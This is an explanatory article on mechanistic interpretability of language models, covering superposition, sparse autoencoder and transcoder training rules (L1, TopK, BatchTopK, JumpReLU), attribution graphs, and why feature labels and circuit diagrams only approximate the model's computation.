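# Sparse features and circuits as approximations of a language model's internal concepts, and the uncertainty of their human labels

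## Neurons, features, circuits and labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its main methods takes the long lists of numbers that a language model computes while processing text and rewrites each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers trace how features act on one another to produce an output, draw the result as a diagram called a circuit, and give the features short names such as "Texas" or "say a capital". The method descends from older work on sparse coding in neuroscience and signal processing, and by mid-2024 it had reached models with billions of parameters, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). Researchers still dispute how closely the features, diagrams and names match the model, and the evidence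 differs for each.

### From text to activations

Most language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$, each layer performs two additions:

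$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \text{MLP}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Attention moves information between token positions. At each position, it assigns weights to the available positions and adds in a weighted mixture of information from them. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to the position's vector, so the vector after any layer equals the starting vector plus everything that attention and the MLP layers have added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this sum into a score for every possible next token.

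An MLP layer has some inner structure that matters for what follows. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$. The matrix $W_1$ typically expands the vector into a much longer list, the function $\sigma$ acts on each entry of that list by itself, and $W_2$ brings the result back to the original length. A common choice for $\sigma$ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the longer list is a neuron, and its value on a given token is its activation. (The same word serves for the whole list of numbers at one layer and one token position.)

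Because $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, the neurons are special axes of the space they span. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no such axes, because one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and still have the same model. It is therefore reasonable to ask what a single neuron responds to, but there is little point in asking the same about the 512th entry of the residual stream.

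### Why single neurons are hard to read

Some neurons stand for a single concept, especially in vision models, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. The aggregator site Longterm Wiki reproduces a description of one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use the term only if a neuron responds to several concepts and changing its activation alters behaviour connected with each of them. Similarly, the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in the human brain also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*, as Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

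The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions in activation space. The idea that a concept might be a direction is older. In early word-embedding models, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was near the vector for "queen", as though gender were a direction. If a concept is a direction, the amount of it in an activation is the length of the activation's projection onto that direction. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since it has known exceptions, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

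A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A plane is enough to show how sharing works and what it costs. Place three directions at 120 degrees to one another, for red, green and blue:

$$(1,\,0), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

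Suppose red, green and blue are represented by three unit directions in a plane, 120° apart, and a colour is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the amount of that primary. Pure red at strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and −1/2 along each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, which recovers the colour exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same geometry as a worked example. If green is added at full strength, the readings for red, green and blue become 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU leaves the right two colours at half their true strength. If green is added at only 0.4, its reading is −0.1, and the ReLU removes it along with the negative blue reading. When all three primaries are equally strong, they cancel, so white is represented by the same point as black.

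Ivanitskiy and colleagues, the source of the colour example, give a less extreme collision in which a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) occupy the same point. The ambiguity disappears if each colour contains at most two primaries, because each point in the plane then belongs to exactly one mixture. Concepts can therefore share dimensions when few of them are present at once.

Small networks can learn this arrangement in training. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five artificial input properties, of differing importance, into two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues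 say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can have other causes. For example, if two concepts have perpendicular directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts even though the directions don't overlap.

### Dictionaries, features, labels and circuits

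If the hypothesis is roughly right, the thing to look for is a set of directions, more numerous than the neurons, of which only a few are active at a time. A dictionary is a learned guess at such a set. It expresses an activation $h$ as

$$h = b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m + e,$$

where the $d_i$ are fixed directions, $b$ is a constant, and the $z_i$ are the activations of the features, nearly all of them zero on any one token. The leftover $e$ is the reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations in this way. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, and so stands in for the layer's computation.

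Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models and much of this research, explains the word "dictionary" by comparison with English. In its analogy, neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and features combine into internal states as words combine into sentences. The comparison makes the method look a little better than it is, because nobody disputes which words a printed sentence contains, while the features in a dictionary are determined by a training procedure.

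"Feature" has no agreed definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They used the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) concede that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy".

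In the usage that assumes least, a feature is one unit of a learned dictionary, which is different from a variable that the model itself computes with. Such a variable might correspond to one feature or several, and a feature might match nothing the model uses. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) observes that there is no settled mathematical criterion for whether an SAE has captured the "semantic atoms" of the model's internal language. Some researchers call the dictionary's units "latents" to mark this difference. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, keep "feature" because they think it better conveys the part these units play in a computation, although whether the units play that part is still in question.

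A label is a short description of a feature in ordinary language. A person or another model usually writes it after looking at passages on which the feature is active, and sometimes at the output tokens it promotes.

A circuit is a set of connected features that researchers credit with producing a behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". In their circuit, features labelled "Dallas" promote features labelled "Texas", which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The circuit also includes a more direct path. Feature-based circuits like this one usually explain one output on one prompt. Other circuit research uses whole attention heads and MLP layers instead of features, and looks for the smallest set that reproduces an ability across a dataset.

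### Three approximations

Anyone who reads the Dallas diagram as an account of the model relies on three substitutions, each resting on the one before.

To build circuits, Ameisen and colleagues replace the model's MLP layers with the features of a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to that layer and all later ones. The resulting replacement model sometimes gives the same output as the original but often does not, because errors compound from layer to layer. For any single prompt, they therefore copy the attention patterns from the original run and add error nodes, which supply what the features miss but have no interpretation. All the outputs then match the original exactly. They would also match with a much worse transcoder, because the error nodes make up the whole difference, however large it is.

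Researchers use a pruned attribution graph to represent the model's computation. The full graph, which shows how features, tokens and errors contribute to one output, can have millions of edges even when the prompt is short. With their default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten, which reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges remain, so researchers merge features by hand into supernodes and treat each group as one. In a prompt that called for the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them into one supernode because only the initial D mattered for this answer.

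A name stands in for a feature. Lindsey and colleagues call the labels in their diagrams "very rough interpretations".

Features, circuits and labels can each fail while the other two hold. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which their method copies but does not explain, and neither better features nor better labels would make that influence visible in the graph. In their graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on the athlete. That feature may really contribute to "basketball" on this prompt, but the label would mislead anyone who saw the feature elsewhere. Even if every label predicted exactly where its feature was active, the dictionary could still leave a large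 part of every activation in the error term.

### Four claims that need different tests

Much of the disagreement over these methods arises because researchers use evidence for one claim to support another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, separates claims of recoverability, semantic interpretability, mechanistic faithfulness and behavioural utility. A feature might predict whether a text is positive or negative, help a researcher steer the model towards positive text, or contribute to the model's own classification of sentiment, but none of these implies the others.

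Recoverability is the claim that the dictionary has found structure that was really there. Testing this directly requires knowing the true structure. Researchers know it for synthetic data they generate themselves, but there is no agreed inventory of the structure in a language model. A small reconstruction error does not show that a dictionary has found the true structure, because quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the same activations.

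Semantic interpretability is the claim that a feature's label predicts either which inputs activate the feature or how the feature affects the output. Lamsiyah and colleagues count it as weak evidence when a label fits a few passages chosen because the feature was active on them. Correct predictions on unseen passages, some with the concept and some without, are better evidence. The best evidence comes from testing the label on near misses and neighbouring features, since a label that fits other features equally well does not identify this one.

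Utility is success at a stated task, compared with other ways of doing it. The survey's example is a text's language. LangSAE removes language-related components from text representations so that a search engine can match meanings across languages. CLaS-Bench, a benchmark for steering, gives higher scores to methods that push a model to answer in a chosen language. Both kinds of method may work well without showing what determines the language an unedited model answers in.

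Mechanistic faithfulness, the claim that the circuit is the model's own way of producing the output, is the hardest to establish. The natural test is to change the feature and see whether the output changes as the circuit predicts. Lamsiyah and colleagues adapt a 2024 argument by Makelov and colleagues to show how such a test can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose a model's state is three numbers and its output is the sum of the last two. On input A the state is (2, 0, 1) and the output is 1; on input B the state is (0, 0, 0) and the output is 0. The first number differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output. The second would change the output if it varied, but it is 0 on both inputs. Only the third makes the outputs differ.

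A researcher now proposes that the direction (1, 1, 0) carries the difference, and copies A's component along that direction into B. B's state becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The experiment has worked by the usual standard, although the third number did not change. The edit used a number that the model ignores to change one that had been idle, which created a route to the output that the model does not normally use. The opposite error can also occur: if a model computes the same thing in two places, removing one of them may change nothing, even though the model was using it.

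In the survey's grading, an intervention that produces the predicted effect is therefore moderate evidence of a mechanism. Stronger evidence requires controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale, and their standard for the highest level is similar. The account must predict how the model's internal states and outputs would change under conditions it was not fitted to.

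## How a dictionary of sparse features is trained

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the language model on a large body of text and record its activations at one layer, each of which is a list of numbers. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) recorded 8 billion of these lists from a transformer with a single layer. Researchers then train the autoencoder on the lists, without the text that produced them, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. Training adjusts the autoencoder's weights until it can rebuild each list closely from a few features.

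### Encoder, decoder and loss

The encoder turns an activation $h$, a list of $n$ numbers, into $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is usually many times larger than $n$:

$$z_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + \beta_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Here $w_i$ is the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $\beta_i$ is a constant called its bias. The dot product $w_i \cdot h$ is large when $h$ extends far in the direction of $w_i$. A negative bias keeps the feature at zero unless the match is strong enough. The decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its activation:

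$$\hat h = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i d_i.$$

The directions $d_i$ and the constant $b$ make up the dictionary. The reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from $h$ by the error $e$. Each feature has a vector $w_i$ for detecting it and a vector $d_i$ for adding it to the reconstruction, and the two may differ.

Training minimises the average, over all recorded activations, of a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \|d_i\|.$$

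The first term is the squared length of the error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by the length $\|d_i\|$ of its direction. The number $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet. Without the factor $\|d_i\|$, training could lower the penalty without making the features sparser, because halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding every direction at length 1.

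Neither term measures what the language model does with the activation or whether a person could understand a feature. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce features that the model uses and people can understand. Bricken and colleagues see an advantage in leaving a feature's effects on the model's output out of training, because those effects can later serve as a check on the feature. That check is less independent for some newer dictionaries. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a few dictionaries with an extra term that measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when the reconstruction replaces the activation.

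### One activation, two descriptions

Suppose a dictionary for a two-dimensional space has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1, and $b$ is zero. The activation (3, 4) then has two exact descriptions:

$$3\,(1,0) + 4\,(0,1) = (3,4) = 5\,(0.6,\,0.8).$$

The coefficients sum to 7 in the first description and 5 in the second, so the loss is lower for the second. The point (3, 4) alone doesn't show which description matches the model. The training rule would favor a single feature with strength 5 even if the model kept two separate quantities along the two axes.

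Training also determines the directions, so the same penalty affects what the dictionary contains. When two properties often occur together in similar proportions, a single direction for the combination lowers the penalty. Autoencoders learn such false combinations in toy models, but whether they do so in language models is among the open problems listed by McDougall and colleagues.

If the activation moves slightly, to (3, 4.5), the best coefficient for the third direction alone is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4, which gives (3.24, 4.32). The squared error is 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09, about 0.3 per cent of the activation's squared length. An exact description requires a second feature, for instance 5 of the third direction and 0.5 of the second. The 0.5 could be a weak but real property or noise, and whether the dictionary includes it depends on $\lambda$.

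*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) considers a dictionary with infinitely many directions and one active feature per token, which is the extreme case of combining low error with few active features. This dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by having a direction for each, but researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

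The coefficients in these examples are the best ones for each activation, worked out by hand. An encoder has to compute its coefficients in one step, using the same weights for every activation. Suppose its vectors equal the three directions and its biases are zero. On (3, 4) the features have activations 3, 4 and 5, and the decoder adds the scaled directions to get (6, 8), twice the original activation. Training has to find weights and biases that reduce this double counting on average, and some of it may remain.

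Stronger methods search for the best coefficients separately for each activation. Bricken and colleagues tried several and settled on the simple encoder, partly because it can handle billions of activations. They also chose it because a stronger method might recover structure that is present in the activations but that the model itself cannot extract. The simple autoencoder is built much like an MLP layer, so they expected the two to be about equally good at separating overlapping directions.

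### L1, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Researchers want to keep L0, the number of active features, low. Gradient descent cannot minimise this count directly, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Training can instead penalise the sum of the activations, which changes smoothly. This L1 penalty pushes weak activations to zero, but it also reduces strong ones.

For the activation (3, 4.5), the best description under the L1 penalty drops the second direction only when $\lambda$ reaches 1.8. By then the coefficient of the third direction has shrunk from 5.4 to 4.5, and the squared error has grown from 0.09 to 0.9. A penalty of $\lambda$ for each active feature, whatever its strength, would drop the second direction as soon as $\lambda$ passed 0.09 and leave the coefficient at 5.4. The newer rules are all designed to avoid this shrinkage by separating the choice of which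 features are active from the estimate of how active they are.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adapted from a 2013 method, keeps the $k$ largest feature activations on each token and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and L0 is $k$ by construction. With the simple encoder above, (3, 4.5) produces activations of 3, 4.5 and 5.4, and TopK with $k = 1$ keeps the 5.4. A feature can drop to zero on a token merely because others were stronger, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a single feature as a detector. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), which used features from GPT-4o as inputs to classifiers, therefore replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training.

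TopK also uses the same number of features on every token. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, let the number vary by keeping the $B \times k$ largest feature activations across a batch of $B$ tokens. Their dictionary used one feature on some tokens and more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few features were the marker that opens a text, where there is little to describe. Outside training, this rule would make a sentence's features depend on whatever else was in the batch, so Bussmann and colleagues switch to a fixed threshold. They set it to the smallest activation kept in a batch, averaged over many batches.

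*Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK as an assumption that every activation contains the same number of features, and BatchTopK as an assumption that the number varies around a fixed average. Neither assumption is based on anything known about language models.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, brought to sparse autoencoders, gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

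$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad u = w_i \cdot h + \beta_i.$$

A threshold removes weak matches without changing strong ones, whereas an ordinary ReLU with a negative bias subtracts the same amount from every match it keeps. The sparsity penalty here is $\lambda$ times L0, which brings back the problem of the missing gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues work around this by considering the average loss over many activations. Raising a threshold slightly affects only the few activations just above it, which become zero. Each of these changes lowers the penalty by $\lambda$ but adds whatever error the feature was preventing, so the threshold settles where these two effects balance. During training, they estimate this trade-off from the activations in a narrow window around the threshold, a technique known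 as a straight-through estimator.

The rules are hard to rank. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found JumpReLU at least as accurate as TopK at equal sparsity. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than either. But when they put the reconstructions back into the smaller Gemma 2 2B, JumpReLU degraded the model's predictions less than BatchTopK did in two of three settings.

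JumpReLU is also less convenient, because a researcher cannot set L0 directly and may have to train several dictionaries to reach the desired value. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* attributes BatchTopK's popularity to how much easier it is to train. McDougall and colleagues kept JumpReLU but penalised the squared distance between L0 and a chosen target. They also penalised features that are active very often, because JumpReLU and TopK both tend to produce a few hard-to-interpret features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens.

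### Transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse autoencoder describes a state of the model, and leaves open how the model got from one state to the next. Between a feature before an MLP layer and a feature after it there may be thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the whole layer with a transcoder. If $x$ is the layer's input, the transcoder computes

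$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

The rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ are the encoder vectors and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions. A transcoder has the same parts as an autoencoder and differs only in its target. It is therefore itself an MLP layer, much wider than the original, with few units active at once.

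The change of target did not seem to make the features harder to interpret. In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features of each kind from Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

Part of an MLP layer's computation is close to linear, and a transcoder uses some of its features to imitate that part. Skip transcoders add a term $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$ to the output, where $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a learned matrix that computes the linear part directly. McDougall and colleagues found that this lowered the error at a given sparsity. The skip term also moves part of the layer's computation out of the labelled features and into an unlabelled matrix.

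If each layer has its own transcoder, a concept that persists through ten layers may need ten nearly identical features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues avoids much of this repetition by letting each feature contribute to several layers. Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ the output of that layer's MLP. The features at layer $\ell$ have activations

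$$z^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}),$$

and the CLT rebuilds each MLP output from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions that features from layer $\ell'$ add at layer $\ell$. In a model with 16 layers, a feature at layer 3 has one encoder vector and 14 decoder vectors, one for each layer from 3 to 16. Training fits all the layers together, with the loss

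$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\!\left(c\, \|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $N$ the number of features in each, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end. The function tanh rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. For weak activations the penalty therefore acts like L1, and for strong ones it is close to a count. The constant $c$ determines how soon it levels off.

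The training rule can also determine whether a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) represents a concept as one feature or several. If the model computes the concept separately at each of several layers, the CLT may still use one feature that writes to all of them, because one active feature incurs a smaller penalty than several. The resulting diagram would be simpler than the model's computation.

CLTs also take a lot of computation to train. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one with 65,536 features at each of the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights. The CLT has roughly 20 billion weights, because every feature needs a decoder vector of 2,048 numbers for each layer it writes to. Training took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,800 processor-hours.

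### From thousands of features to millions

Dictionaries grew quickly. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of their one-layer model, and focused on one with 4,096. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. In June, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens.

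These totals include features that do nothing. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, though a feature for something very rare could also meet this definition. By this measure, 2 per cent of the features in their smallest dictionary were dead, and 65 per cent in their largest, which left about 12 million working features out of 34 million. Gao and colleagues brought the share down to 7 per cent by starting each encoder vector in line with its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the current error.

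The largest dictionary described in 2025 is a CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained it on about 16 billion tokens. Outside researchers cannot run dictionaries for Claude or GPT-4, because the models are private. The largest collection for open models is Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory, and stored about 110 petabytes of data to produce it. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) released autoencoders for every layer of seven models, and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used open transcoders for Qwen 3 that Hanna and colleagues made in 2025.

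| Source | Model | Type | Largest size |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | SAE | 1 million features at each of four layers; 256K at every layer |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M and 1B | CLT | 512K |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen 3 | Transcoder | 163,840 per layer |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen 3 30B and Qwen 3.5 35B | SAE | 128K at every layer |
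| Draye and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 65,536 per layer, about 1 million in all |

The dictionary sizes are not directly comparable. The *Qwen-Scope* autoencoders have about 6.3 million features across the 48 layers of Qwen 3 30B, but neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, so many of those features may be near copies. The size a dictionary needs also depends on the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models within the GPT-4 family needed more features to reach the same error when the number of features active on each token was fixed.

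## How a circuit is traced for one output

At each token position in a prompt, roughly a hundred dictionary features are active, and most of them have little to do with the next token. An attribution graph is meant to show which features matter and how they affect one another. Ameisen and colleagues introduced these graphs in March 2025, extending a method that Dunefsky and colleagues designed for ordinary transcoders. Unlike the other circuit-discovery methods that Barez and colleagues survey, which are applied to the model itself, this one traces circuits in a replacement for the model.

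The acronym prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", will serve as the example. An 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes it with "DAG". Each graph explains one output token, and "DAG" happens to be a single token. (Strictly the token is "dag", because a separate "caps lock" token marks the capitals.)

### Freezing one run

Researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators. Attention patterns are the weights each attention head uses to mix information from different positions. Normalisation denominators are the numbers by which the model divides a residual-stream vector to control its size before it enters a layer. Researchers then rebuild the computation with both held fixed. They replace each MLP output with what the cross-layer transcoder's features contribute at that layer, plus an error term that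 makes up the difference from the original output.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result the local replacement model. It matches the original model's activations and outputs exactly, but only on this prompt. They compare it to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

Freezing makes it possible to calculate how much one feature contributes to another. Suppose a vector is the sum of two parts, (3, 0) and (0, 4), and the model divides it by its length, which is 5. The first part contributes 0.6 to the result. If the second part doubles, the length rises to about 8.5 and the first part's contribution falls to 0.35. Freezing the divisor at 5 keeps that contribution at 0.6, whatever the size of the second part.

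Attention is also nonlinear. A head multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix and takes a weighted sum of the results, but the weights depend on the vectors themselves. Once the weights are fixed, only multiplication by constants and addition remain. The features replace the MLP neurons, which would be another source of nonlinearity, so the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. Before that threshold is applied, doubling a source feature's activation doubles its effect on the next feature, and the effects of several sources add up.

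However, the graph takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't be used to explain them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) tried to explain these patterns in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: input tokens, active features, error nodes and candidate output tokens. A feature active at two positions counts as two nodes. Input tokens and error nodes have only outgoing edges. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), an open implementation of the method, uses the ten most likely next tokens as output nodes, or fewer if a smaller number covers 95 per cent of the probability.

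The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, v_{s \to t},$$

where $z_s$ is the source's activation and $v_{s \to t}$ is called a virtual weight. To find the virtual weight, start with the direction that the source adds to the residual stream. Follow it along every route to the target's layer and position, either straight down the residual stream or through one or more frozen attention heads. Take the dot product of what arrives with the target's encoder vector, and add up the results over all routes. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes at several layers, so the sum includes everything it writes before the target reads. The weight is "virtual" because the model stores no such number; it is a product of several matrices.

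Because these effects are linear, the edges that enter a feature add up to its total input, the number that the feature compares with its threshold:

$$u_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}.$$

Suppose a feature has three incoming edges. One source has activation 2 and virtual weight 1.5, so its edge contributes 3. Another has activation 4 and virtual weight −0.25, so its edge contributes −1. An error node contributes 0.5. The total input is 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the feature's threshold is 1.2, its activation is 2.5. This breakdown is exact, but 0.5 of the total comes from the error node, which nobody can interpret. It is also exact only for this run. If the first source were half as active, the total would be 1, which is below the threshold, so the feature's activation would be zero.

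A single backward pass through the frozen model gives all the edges into one node, so the amount of computation grows with the number of active features. On long prompts, researchers can start from the output and work backwards, computing edges only for the nodes that seem most influential so far.

### Influence and pruning

A feature can matter a great deal to the output without any strong direct edge to it, because its effect passes through other features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore score each node by its influence along all paths. They first replace every edge with its absolute value and divide by the total entering the same target, so that each node's incoming edges sum to 1. In the example, the edges 3, −1 and 0.5 become 6/9, 2/9 and 1/9. If $\bar A$ is the matrix of these normalised edges, the influence matrix is

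$$B = \bar A + \bar A^2 + \bar A^3 + \dots = (I - \bar A)^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers two-step paths, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edge weights. The sum ends because edges only run forward through the layers, so no path can loop.

Suppose the output receives 0.9 of its normalised input from the feature in the example and 0.1 directly from the second source, the one with the negative edge. The feature's influence on the output is then 0.9. The first source acts only through the feature, so its influence is 0.9 × 6/9 = 0.6. The second source has an influence of 0.1 + 0.9 × 2/9 = 0.3, and the error node has 0.1. Because the edges' signs have been removed, these scores measure how much each node contributes, but not whether it raises or lowers the output. The second source might raise the output directly and lower it through the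 feature, and its score would still be 0.3.

To prune the graph, researchers rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones that together account for up to 80 per cent of the total. In the example, the total is 1.9. The feature and the first source account for 79 per cent of it, so pruning removes the other two nodes. The pruned graph is a simple chain from the first source to the feature to the output, and it omits the second source, which was suppressing the feature.

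The edges are then pruned in a similar way. Each edge's score is its normalised strength multiplied by the influence of its target, and the default is to keep the edges that make up 98 per cent of the total score. This typically reduces the number of edges about 500-fold. Dunefsky and colleagues had instead extended the strongest paths one step at a time, keeping a fixed number at each length. That method can lose a feature that acts through many weak paths, whereas a sum over all paths includes their combined effect.

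Researchers choose the thresholds. Ameisen and colleagues call theirs arbitrary, and picked them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. For another acronym prompt, a node threshold of 95 per cent left 236 nodes, the default of 80 per cent left 55, and 70 per cent left 27. *Completeness*, a measure of how much of the computation the remaining features account for, fell from 0.87 to 0.58 over that range. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the 80 per cent threshold for nodes but used 95 per cent for edges.

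The type of dictionary also affects the graph. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made entirely of Copenhagen features when each layer had its own transcoder. A cross-layer transcoder reduced the whole path to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, and it removes the risk that one missing feature breaks the chain. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. If this reinforcement also happens in the original model, the shorter graph omits it.

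### From the graph to the diagram

In the steps so far, people choose a prompt, an output, a dictionary and some thresholds, and software does the rest. Turning the pruned graph into a diagram with a few named boxes takes much more judgement.

People have to name the features. Ameisen and colleagues looked at the usual example passages and promoted tokens, and also at the other features that each one connects to. They found it easiest to name early-layer features that respond to particular words and late-layer features that promote particular tokens. Middle-layer features are more abstract and took more work. The researchers sometimes began with labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable. Using a feature's connections to name it is sensible but risks circularity. If a researcher calls a feature "say DAG" partly because it sits between "say DA_" and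 the output, the neatness of the resulting path is weaker evidence that the path is right.

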